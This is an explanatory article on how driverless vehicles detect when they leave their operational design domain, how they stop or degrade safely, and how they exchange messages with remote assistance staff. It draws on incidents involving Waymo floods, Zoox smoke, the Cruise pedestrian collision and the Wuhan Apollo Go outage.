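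An out-of-distribution monitor and an ODD monitor can disagree even when both work correctly. The ODD describes the vehicle's surroundings in terms such as road type and rainfall, while the training data are a collection of images, and the two may not cover the same conditions. When Dario and colleagues checked their 12,212 training images against the approach cone in their ODD, only about 64% were inside it. They discarded the rest, but a network trained on the whole set would have learned from many views outside its ODD.

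The out-of-distribution monitor may raise an alarm even when the vehicle is within its specification. For the invented robotaxi, this could happen at night in light rain, when shop signs are reflected in the wet road, if its training data contain few such scenes. The monitor could also fail to raise an alarm when a vehicle is somewhere it isn't allowed to drive. California has barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, but the company's software has presumably been trained on a great deal of freeway driving, so images from a freeway would resemble its training data.

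A vehicle must therefore obey its ODD limits even when the image is familiar, and its network may fail to interpret what is on a road where the vehicle is permitted to drive. Some alarms are also more informative to a remote agent than others. "Rainfall above 10 mm per hour" identifies a reason to stop, but after "unusual image" the agent still has to find out what is wrong. A monitor that measures only brightness and edges may accept an image of an object that the network has never encountered, because the image looks ordinary by those measures.

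### Missed exits and false alarms

Engineers can usually make a monitor more sensitive by changing its threshold, but it will then raise more false alarms. The following example uses invented numbers to show how quickly false alarms add up in a large fleet.

A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each driving 15 hours a day, covers 45,000 vehicle-hours daily. If a vehicle leaves its ODD once every 500 hours on average, the fleet has 90 true exits a day. The company can choose between two monitors:

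| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Exits detected | 95% | 99% |
| Exits missed per day | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| False alarm rate | one per 100 hours | one per 20 hours |
| False alarms per day | 450 | 2,250 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 4% |

Each day, monitor B detects 3.6 more exits but raises 1,800 more false alarms, or 500 for each additional exit. It is the better choice only if missing an exit does more than 500 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true of deep water but is unlikely to be true of rain at 11 mm per hour when the limit is 10, so it makes sense to set the sensitivity separately for each hazard.

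False alarms also cause harm. A car that stops unnecessarily can block an ambulance or make the driver behind brake hard, and each alarm that reaches the operations centre takes up an agent's time. Monitor B raises about 25 false alarms for every true one, so agents may get used to dismissing alarms and dismiss a true one too quickly.

Better information about where exits are likely can ease the trade-off. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun proposes a Bayesian model that combines results from pre-deployment testing with live data to make warnings more accurate. Suppose that in the invented fleet, exits are ten times as common on low-lying streets during a storm. If monitor A's detection and false alarm rates stay the same there, about 66% of its alarms will be true instead of 16%. The ADS could reasonably respond more cautiously to an alarm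 there than to the same alarm on a dry hill.

### Flooded streets

Handling floods safely requires every part of this process to work. The car has to detect the water, the company has to set a limit on when and where the car can drive, and the ADS has to respond properly once the car reaches the water.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the recall report NHTSA published, the car detected "potentially untraversable" water and continued at reduced speed. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026), and crews recovered it four days later.

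Detection worked well enough here to give a reason to stop, but the response failed. Slowing down is often a sensible reaction to an uncertain hazard. For example, Waymo's June software update for freeway roadworks makes cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. However, deep water can carry away a car even when it is moving slowly.

Waymo's limits also seem to have been too loose. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, but not whether they were issued before the car entered the water. Waymo also had an earlier warning when another of its empty cars became stuck in high water in the city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

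Later on 20 April, Waymo tightened the limits for its whole fleet, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This interim remedy made it less likely that a car would meet deep water but, as described in the filing, did not change what the car would do there. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

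The weakness of this interim remedy became apparent in Atlanta on 20 May 2026, when more than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour. An empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

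The weather limit therefore failed because the information behind it arrived too late. It is less clear whether the car itself detected the water, since Waymo's public explanation was about the speed of the storm. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Rachel Knudsen, a passenger in another car, said it passed one pool of water but did not slow as much as she expected before hitting a second. Her account suggests that her car failed either to detect the water or to respond adequately, but it cannot show which.

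Waymo said only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed, according to a later Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) report. Service there stopped for about a week. Two days after the flood, the company also paused service in four Texas cities because storms were forecast.

Weather alerts can warn of flooding from rain, but not from something like a burst water main. In that case, the car would have to detect the water and stop by itself. Waymo did not answer when the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how its cars would respond.

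More cautious cars are more likely to stop when they could safely continue. In early May, a Waymo stalled at water on a road in Austin while human drivers passed easily in the next lane, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today. This may have been a false alarm, but other Waymos in Austin drove into a flooded street before stalling, so a stationary car does not prove that its monitor is oversensitive.

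On 18 November 2026, central San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain, nearly as much as it normally gets in the month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had been tracking the storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road. Waymo paused the service shortly after 11 a.m., but by then cars were already blocking traffic. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, counted at least five stranded Waymos.

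The cars got stuck in different ways. One stopped in the shallowest lane of a flooded junction and blocked other drivers. Another was disabled in a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. A passenger in a third waited half an hour before remote staff got the car into the right-hand lane. Videos described in Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) show another car standing in a flooded crosswalk and one telling its rider to stay inside.

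Waymo has not published a cause for these stops. Some of the cars may have detected the water and stopped, as the car in San Antonio should have done, although a busy junction is a bad place to stop. The clearer failure was in the limit, because Waymo had good information about the storm and acted on it, but kept enough cars in service for several to get stuck.

The company was more cautious the next time, pausing service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because it expected heavy rain and flooding. The pause followed several days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Such a pause does not depend on any car recognising deep water. Like a very sensitive monitor, however, it stops some cars unnecessarily, because it applies to the whole region, including streets that would have stayed passable.

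### Smoke at a fire scene

Forecasts help less with smoke, because a building fire can start at any time. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi met heavy smoke that hid firefighters' work, and there were no traffic cones around the scene. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote agent, and first responders put out cones that closed two of the three through-lanes.

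According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox's software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. The main failure was therefore in detection, unlike in San Antonio, where the car detected the hazard and drove on. The Zoox car evidently detected something eventually, since it braked, but only after entering the scene. The filing does not state whether the car's ODD excluded heavy smoke, so the car may also have lacked a defined limit for it.

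Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles with the affected software, though it found no other event of this kind. It first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, which depend on someone telling the company where the fire is. On 15 July it released an update to improve how the cars detect and respond to smoke, which should help even when the company doesn't know about a fire.

An out-of-distribution monitor might have flagged the smoke sooner, because smoke alters brightness and hides edges much as fog does. But in the landing experiment, the simple monitor rejected about 95% of images in the heaviest fog and only about 40% in the lightest. A car approaching a fire may meet thin smoke first, and this kind of monitor is least likely to raise an alarm then, even though an early alarm would be the most useful.

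Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, the week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. A car that detects a fire late can end up stopped among the firefighters.

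## What the vehicle does before any human answers

A car at 65 mph covers about 29 metres every second, and a remote agent needs at least a few seconds to answer a request. The automated driving system (ADS) must therefore make the first response to a limit by itself. That response need not be a stop, because many problems do not prevent the ADS from driving. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, reserves these manoeuvres for when the ADS cannot continue driving.

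### From slowing down to stopping in the lane

The table lists six responses, from the mildest to the most severe. The entries for the stops draw on *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, and *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a simulation study from Keio University in Japan. The other entries follow from what each manoeuvre involves.

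| Response | What the vehicle must still detect | What it must still control |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on more slowly | Everything that ordinary driving requires, though at shorter range | Steering, braking and propulsion |
| Change route | The same, plus its own position and the conditions on the new route | Steering, braking and propulsion |
| Leave at the next exit | Lane markings, traffic in neighbouring lanes and the ramp | The same, with enough power to reach the exit |
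| Stop off the road | A free space and a clear path into it | The same, at low speed |
| Stop at the edge | The shoulder or kerb, any barrier, and traffic in the lanes it crosses | Steering and braking, with enough speed to get there |
| Stop in the lane | Traffic ahead and behind, and lane markings if the road bends | Braking, and steering if the road bends |

Continuing at a lower speed is a form of degraded driving. The consortium accepts degraded driving when backup parts let a car finish its trip after a failure, possibly at a lower speed or only on certain types of road. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fail-degraded" for a system that still does its job, with reduced performance but without unreasonable risk. The Waymo car that slowed for a flooded road in San Antonio showed that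 slowing down does not always meet that definition.

The car can change route when a limit applies only to some roads, such as when rain rules out freeways but not city streets. Leaving at the next exit needs more preparation, because the car may have to cross several lanes first. The European Patent Office's *Precautionary Planning of Minimal Risk Maneuvers* (2023), a published patent application, describes a planner that measures the distance to the end of the operational design domain (ODD) while the car is still driving normally. Measuring the distance works for a limit at a known place, such as the edge of the mapped area, but not for sudden smoke.

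If the car has to stop, the consortium prefers that it park outside the driving lanes. ISO classifies stops by how much control they need. In a road-shoulder stop the car changes lanes, in an in-lane stop it steers only to stay in its lane, and in a straight stop it only brakes.

The Keio study shows how one failed camera can rule out some of these stops. Without its right-hand camera, a car that drives on the right cannot judge whether the shoulder is usable. Without its front camera, it cannot detect the lane markings, so the study advises against changing lanes or steering to stay in lane. The car can then only brake in a straight line, which takes it out of its lane on a bend. Even with every necessary sensor working, a car may have to wait for a gap before it can reach the shoulder. The study's software lets the car keep driving at reduced speed while it waits, for at most 200 m, the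 distance over which it had reliable data before the failure.

Stopping in the lane also requires some parts to be working. The consortium wants every car to keep enough reserve power to brake to a halt from its top speed, and to hold itself still without power. If the ADS itself fails completely, a separate vehicle function has to stop the car. The standards classify this as a failure mitigation strategy, not a minimal risk manoeuvre.

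### The case for a hierarchy of stops

The consortium points out that the J3016 definition of a minimal risk condition sets no criteria for whether a stop is acceptable. A car stopped in a parking bay and a car stopped in the middle lane of a freeway could both meet the definition.

In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions. They reason that a company can limit its safety case to the ODD, so that it does not have to prove that its cars are safe on every road and in all weather. This is valid only if the ADS can stay inside the ODD throughout its operation. A minimal risk condition makes this possible, because a car that is about to leave the ODD can stop instead. But some faults leave the car able to do less than others, so a single type of stop will be impossible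 after some faults and needlessly drastic after others.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, summarise how the 2021 paper judges whether a stop is acceptable. It considers how often cars make such stops, how risky the position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. The simplest way to combine these is to multiply them:

total risk = number of stops × risk per minute in that position × minutes until the car leaves it

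Suppose, using invented figures, that a minute stopped in a traffic lane carries ten units of risk and a minute on the shoulder carries one. If the company takes an average of 6 minutes to clear a car from a lane and 40 minutes to collect one from the shoulder, the average stop carries 60 units of risk in the lane and 40 on the shoulder. The shoulder is only a third less risky, even though its risk per minute is a tenth of the lane's. If the company could clear the lane in 3 minutes, stopping there would carry less risk than the shoulder, at 30 units.

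The best stop therefore depends partly on how fast the operations centre works. This fits poorly with the principle that a Level 4 vehicle does not need remote staff to be safe. The car may reach its stop without help, but the risk keeps growing until somebody moves it or it can drive away.

Kröger and Brettin also conclude that a car should perhaps not drive where it could not make an acceptable stop, such as on a long bridge without a shoulder, even if it can drive there well. Applied strictly, this rule would remove many useful roads from the ODD.

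### The same fault on a city street and a freeway

Suppose a robotaxi loses its right-hand camera but its front camera, lidar and radar still work. The speeds below are invented. The second row assumes gentle braking at 2 m/s², and the third assumes the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

| | City street | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the robotaxi and other traffic | 40 km/h | 105 km/h |
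| Distance the robotaxi needs to stop | 31 m | 213 m |
| Distance at which a driver behind must notice the stopped car | 27 m | 115 m |
| Energy of a full-speed impact, compared with the city street | 1 | 6.9 |

On the city street, the car can reasonably stop in its lane and ask for help. Drivers in towns expect to meet stopped vehicles and can usually see one from 27 m away. Kröger and Brettin think the remote operator should still try to get the car out of traffic, but they consider this less urgent than on a highway.

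Stopping in a freeway lane is usually unsafe. The shoulder would be better, but the car has lost the camera it needs to check it. The strategy in *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* would have the car brake in its lane, because it assumes that the car must stop. If the company has tested its cars without this camera, a better option would be for the restricted operational domain to include driving in the right-hand lane at reduced speed as far as the next exit. The front camera can still follow the lane markings, and lidar and radar can detect traffic on the right.

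So the cautious response to the same fault is to stop at once in the city but keep driving on the freeway. If the front camera failed too, the freeway car would be unable to detect the lane markings and would have to brake where it was.

### The argument for stopping by default

Many engineers and companies treat stopping as the safe choice whenever the ADS is in doubt. The argument has three premises: the vehicle perceives its surroundings accurately, a stopped vehicle endangers nobody, and stops are rare and independent of each other. If all three hold, an unnecessary stop delays a passenger and does little other harm, whereas driving on might kill someone.

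### An accurate picture of the surroundings: the Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors (GM).

Exponent, the engineering consultancy Cruise hired to investigate, found that the ADS had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided (IoT M2M Council, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). But the software could not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*). It lost track of her after the first impact.

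The robotaxi ran over the woman and stopped. The ADS classified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over to the outermost lane. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors behind this decision: the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Instead it dragged her 20 feet and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs, which were partly in view of one of its cameras. She survived with severe injuries.

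*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the pullover was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. It also reports that Cruise's remote assistance contractors seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The company's crisis response team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

In its first contacts with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune (2024). On 24 October the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. Cruise halted its operations. Its chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).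 Much of the public account comes from investigators whom Cruise paid. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that GM was also a client of the law firm that reviewed Cruise's conduct, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

Defenders of stopping can reply that Cruise's mistake was to move again, because the car would not have dragged anyone if it had stayed where it first stopped. Koopman similarly writes that waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian would have avoided the dragging.

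Stopping at the edge of the road is usually preferred to stopping in the lane, but that preference cannot apply after a collision. The ADS cannot be left to judge which collisions matter, because that judgement is what failed. The safest rule would be for the vehicle to stay where it is after any contact until a person has looked, even though some cars would then block a lane because of a scraped bumper.

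### A stopped vehicle endangers nobody

Brettin and colleagues summarise an earlier simulation, run by some of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following it. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe under their assumptions. Events in real traffic support this conclusion. When robotaxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, several rear-end collisions followed, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

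Defenders answer that a proper minimal risk manoeuvre is gentler than this. ISO describes the manoeuvre's aim as stopping in the safest achievable way rather than as quickly as possible, and allows the car to break traffic rules if that lowers the risk. Brettin and colleagues agree that braking without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The Keio engineers tried a more careful version in simulation. A car travelling at 90 km/h lost its lidar and front radars while another car was closing in from 50 m behind. The software assumed a stationary obstacle 100 m ahead, where it had last detected a vehicle, and interrupted its braking three times to give the driver behind more room. The car stopped 1.3 m short of the assumed obstacle. The manoeuvre worked, but it depended on the driver behind reacting two seconds after the braking began, helped by a warning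 on the outside of the car. A slower reaction could easily have used up the remaining margin.

Defenders of stopping in the lane also point out that the car sometimes has nowhere better to go. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium gives the examples of a broken axle, a flooded road, and stop-and-go traffic that keeps a car from reaching the roadside before its backup power runs out. In such cases, stopping in the lane may well be the least dangerous option. These cases justify keeping the option available, but it still carries risk, and they give no reason to choose it when the car could still reach the shoulder.

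### Rare and independent stops: Wuhan

Around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive reports of robotaxis stopping in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police later said more than 100 cars had stopped and gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). They reported no injuries.

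FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes an account of a passenger whose car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen displayed instructions to stay inside with the seatbelt fastened and a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The passenger then opened the door and left.

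TechNode reports that other passengers found that SOS buttons failed and customer hotlines were busy. Some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out even though the doors opened. Local media reported that some people were inside for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

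Police officers and Apollo Go staff went from car to car, led all the passengers out by the early hours of 1 April, and towed the vehicles away. Apollo Go suspended its service across the city that day, and on 2 April the municipal transport bureau said the authorities had begun an investigation and would publish the results. Cars returned to some outlying districts in August, but by early September Baidu had not explained what went wrong.

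凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology report, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that this triggered a programmed stop on the spot. It does not give the basis for this claim. If the claim is correct, the cars' own sensors may have been working normally, and at least some of the cars could have tried to reach the edge of the road.

Whatever the cause, the stops were clearly not independent. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that the Wuhan fleet has more than 1,000 vehicles. Suppose, using an invented rate, that each of 1,000 cars stopped once every 1,000 hours on average, or about one stop an hour across the city. If the stops were independent, the chance of 100 in the same hour would be less than one in 10¹⁵⁰. Such an hour is quite possible if the cars share a server, map or software version,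 or if an outside event affects many of them at once, like the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

FintecDaily quotes an industry insider who defended the stops, saying that an emergency probably triggered the cars' safety checks and that stopping was a deliberate way to protect people. That could be true of each car, but a tow truck that can deal with one stranded car cannot deal with a hundred, and the insider does not address this problem. Outsiders also cannot check whether isolated stops are rare, because companies do not publish how often their vehicles need help.

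One remedy is to coordinate the stops. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (2021) reports field tests in which roadside equipment helped vehicles spread out their requests for a driver to take over, and told them where they could stop safely. However, this needs a working radio link, and that link may be what fails.

The other remedy is to require more of each car. A draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed on 16 June 2026, would require an ADS to handle the situation on board when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. In the United States, Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants J3016 to set a "floor" for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a vehicle that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather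 than Level 4. Requiring more of each car seems the more promising remedy because it still works when the network is down.

### Restarting after a stop

The reason a car stopped determines what must happen before it moves again. A car waiting behind a double-parked van is still inside its ODD and able to drive, so ISO calls this a temporary stop, and the car can continue when the way is clear. But once a minimal risk manoeuvre has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically, even if the problem disappears while the car is still braking.

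European Union rules, as Kröger and Brettin describe them, let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause has gone. That confirmation can come from the ADS checking itself, from an operator on board or at a distance, or from both. Under this wording, a car that stopped because of heavy rain could in principle check its sensors after the rain and drive off without human involvement. The ISO standard would not allow this, because it always requires some human interaction before operation resumes.

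In Germany, the remote operator checks the manoeuvres that the stationary car proposes and accepts one, or suggests an alternative if the car requests it. Swiss rules require a driver on the spot if the ADS cannot move the car away by itself.

A successful self-check is not always enough. The Cruise car would have needed to establish that nobody was underneath it, which its sensors had already failed to do. A human check after a collision is therefore worth the delay. On a freeway, a stopped car also has to rejoin fast traffic. Kröger and Brettin suggest that an operator might sensibly leave it on the shoulder even when the rain has stopped and it could continue.

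The rules are least helpful when the cause of the stop has not gone away. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed provisions for moving a defective car, or one that has lost only its backup power supply and could still drive. Their findings are expert judgement from two brainstorming sessions, with at most eight participants, on five possible causes of a stop. They considered private cars, but the difficulties they describe would also apply to robotaxis. If an operator tries to move a faulty car from a freeway lane to the shoulder, the connection may drop halfway or the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane. Drivers who have been steering around the stationary car may not expect it to move. They conclude that the operator will sometimes have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and taking an unacceptable risk to move it.

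## What the vehicle reports, when, and over what link

An operator deciding whether to move a stopped car has to rely on what the car has sent. The car sends some information continuously and some only when something happens, and either kind can be out of date before anyone reads it.

### Status, alerts and requests

Driverless vehicles send three kinds of message to an operations centre: continuous status messages about the vehicle's condition, alerts about events, and requests for an answer or permission from a remote agent. Companies publish little about the format of these messages, so the table combines their descriptions of remote work with what each message needs to contain to be useful.

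| | Status | Alert | Assistance request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Position, speed, charge, faults and driving mode | Type of event, time, place, and sensor data from around that moment | A question or a proposed plan, with camera images and other sensor data |
| Trigger | A timer | A collision, a hard stop, an open door, or a passenger pressing the SOS button | The automated driving system (ADS) is unsure how to proceed, or needs permission |
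| Does the vehicle wait for a reply? | No | No | Often, until its time runs out |
| Main reader | Fleet software and the staff who watch it | A response team or rider support | A remote agent |

The British definition of remote assistance as "event-driven" fits the last column. Remote monitoring relies on the other two.

The driving mode shows staff whether the ADS is driving normally, is in a restricted operational domain, is carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre or has finished one. Without it, a car waiting at a red light looks the same on a map as one that has broken down.

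An alert needs no reply because the ADS has already responded to the event. After a collision, for example, the car brakes and then reports it. If the company requires a person to check the scene before the car moves again, the collision also leads to an assistance request.

A single problem can produce all three kinds of message. A falling battery level first appears as a number in the status data. When the level drops below a threshold, it triggers an alert, and if the car then can't find anywhere to park, it has to send a request for help.

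The car cannot report something it has not detected, such as roadworks it failed to recognise, so the operations centre may first hear about the problem from the police.

### How long the vehicle can wait for an answer

A vehicle that asks for help while it is still moving has a deadline. It must keep enough time to stop safely if nobody answers:

time left for an answer = time to the limit − time for the minimal risk manoeuvre

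Suppose, with invented figures, that a robotaxi is 500 m from the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) and travelling at 15 m/s, or about 34 mph. It will reach the edge in 33 seconds. A minimal risk manoeuvre takes 12 seconds, which leaves 21 seconds to get an answer. If an agent needs 15 seconds to understand the scene and reply, and the messages take half a second in total to cross the link, the request can wait in a queue for just under 6 seconds.

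In the next table, the speed or the distance varies. The manoeuvre is fixed at 12 seconds, although stopping from a higher speed would take longer.

| | City street | Freeway | Slower approach | Late detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the limit | 500 m | 500 m | 500 m | 150 m |
| Speed | 15 m/s | 29 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Time to the limit | 33.3 s | 17.2 s | 50.0 s | 10.0 s |
| Left after the manoeuvre | 21.3 s | 5.2 s | 38.0 s | −2.0 s |
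| Left for a queue | 5.8 s | none | 22.5 s | none |

On the freeway, the agent would have about 5 seconds to give an answer that takes 15. The car would have to send its request at least 800 m before the limit, even with no queue. On the city street, slowing from 15 to 10 m/s adds almost 17 seconds, so it makes sense for a car to slow down as soon as it sends a request, if the traffic behind has room to react.

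If the car detects a limit late, as it might with thick smoke around a bend, it does not have time even for its normal manoeuvre. It has to brake harder or accept a worse stopping place, and can ask for help only afterwards. Long warnings are realistic mainly for limits already on a map, in a forecast or in a report from another vehicle.

The calculation also depends on how the car estimates distance and answer time. If the car overestimates the distance by 100 m, it loses 6.7 seconds, enough to use up the whole allowance for the queue. Waymo told Senator Markey that advice arrives within seconds on average, but a car that plans around the average will run out of time whenever an answer is much slower. It would be safer to plan around a longer time, such as the time within which 95% of replies arrive.

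When 12 seconds remain, the car in the example must start its manoeuvre, even if an agent is still typing a reply. A reply that arrives after that may be too late, because ISO's standard does not allow the ADS to return to normal driving automatically once the manoeuvre has begun.

A car that has already stopped behind a double-parked van can wait safely for minutes, but it delays the traffic behind it.

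### Asking early or asking when stuck

The earlier a vehicle requests help, the more time a remote agent has to answer, but vehicles that ask early often don't need the answer. Waymo says the ADS usually resolves the issue before an agent replies, which suggests that many of its vehicles' requests are like this.

Suppose that 100 robotaxis an hour approach roadworks and that 20 of them would get stuck there without help (again, the numbers are invented). If every car sends a request in advance and each answer takes 15 seconds, the agents spend 25 minutes of every hour on this site. If only the stuck cars send requests, the agents spend 5 minutes on it, but those cars block the lane for at least 5 minutes in total.

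An early request may also be harder to answer. From 400 m away, a camera shows little of a gap between two cones, so an agent cannot judge whether the car will fit through it. Questions about the whole road, such as whether it is closed, are easier because the agent may be able to answer them by checking a map or calling the police.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 caused a sharp rise in precautionary requests from Waymo's cars, and a backlog formed. Waymo says its cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" first (quoted in techyes, *Waymo explains Saturday's self-driving shutdown in San Francisco*). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Waymo acknowledged that the backlog made traffic worse (Gizmodo). City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more (Wang,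 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

A car that requests confirmation at a dark traffic signal may be able to cross without it, but it obstructs traffic while it waits for an answer. One remedy is to give each request a deadline and a default action. For example, if no answer came within ten seconds and the car's sensors showed a clear junction, it could proceed as at a four-way stop.

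Driving on by default when no answer arrives would be wrong for the car in Austin that sent a query about whether it had detected a school bus with active signals. It might have passed children crossing the road. The default should depend on whether driving on or waiting by mistake would do more harm, so some cars will still have to wait for an answer.

Better information can also make a request unnecessary. After the outage, Waymo said it was updating its cars to recognise power cuts better, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. If a car has information about a power cut, it is less likely that a traffic light that appears dark is actually a red light the camera missed.

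### The delay on the link

In 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case latency, the delay between sending a message and its arrival. The table shows the one-way latencies they reported and how far a vehicle travels in that time at 35 mph.

| Company | One-way latency | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | 2.3 m |
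| Waymo, agents overseas | 250 ms | 3.9 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 1.6–2.2 m; worst case 7.8 m |
| Zoox | worst case 333 ms | 5.2 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.1 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle; 80 ms to it | 4.7 m; 1.3 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | no figure | – |

These figures can't be ranked fairly because some are averages and others are worst cases. Zoox's link may well be faster than Nuro's, even though its figure is 333 ms and Nuro's is 200 ms.

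One-way figures also understate the delay before an agent's response takes effect, since the images must reach the agent and the response must travel back. For Motional, the two directions add up to 380 ms. A round trip on Waymo's overseas link would take half a second if the link is equally fast both ways, and a car at 35 mph covers nearly 8 m in that time.

Because of this delay, a remote driver who brakes for a pedestrian is reacting to a picture of where the car was several metres earlier, and the car travels further before the command arrives. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous.

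When a remote agent gives the vehicle advice, the agent's thinking time matters far more than the link delay. A 250 ms delay adds less than 2% to an answer that takes 15 seconds. The ADS keeps control of the brakes while it waits, and in many cases the car is standing still.

Markey's office argues that every millisecond can count and that May Mobility's worst-case latency may be too slow in a dangerous situation. It also acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous. The concern seems misplaced for hazards that develop in tenths of a second. The ADS has to handle those by itself, because no remote agent could read the scene and answer in time even over a link with no delay. An unusually long delay could still matter if it used up the few seconds available to respond.

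The missing figure from Tesla is the most important gap in the table because Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves. But their 10 mph limit reduces the effect of any delay. At that speed, a car travels 1.1 m in 250 ms.

### When the link is stale or lost

The vehicle and the operations centre each have to infer a lost link from missing messages, because a failed link cannot carry a report of its own failure. Engineers commonly use a "heartbeat", a short message that each side sends at a fixed interval. If a heartbeat is due every 200 ms, for example, the car might treat the link as lost after one second, when five in a row have failed to arrive. Shortening this timeout reduces the time the car spends relying on a dead connection, but it causes more false alarms during brief gaps in coverage.

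A stale link is harder to detect because messages still arrive. The video may freeze while the heartbeat continues, or images may reach the agent several seconds late. The vehicle can timestamp every image, and the agent's workstation can return that timestamp with the answer, so that the ADS can discard advice based on an image that is too old. The ADS also has to match each answer to its request, so that a late "yes" to one question does not count as the answer to the next.

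Even on a fast link, an agent's answer is based on images at least as old as the time the agent spent answering, so the ADS still has to check the advice against its sensors. Zoox told Markey's office that its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on stale images if it conflicted with reality or was unsafe. Waymo likewise wrote that its ADS can reject suggestions.

This check works best when the advice is a path, because the ADS can detect whether something is in the way. It is much weaker when the agent answers a question the ADS could not resolve itself. The car in Austin requested help with the school bus because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer.

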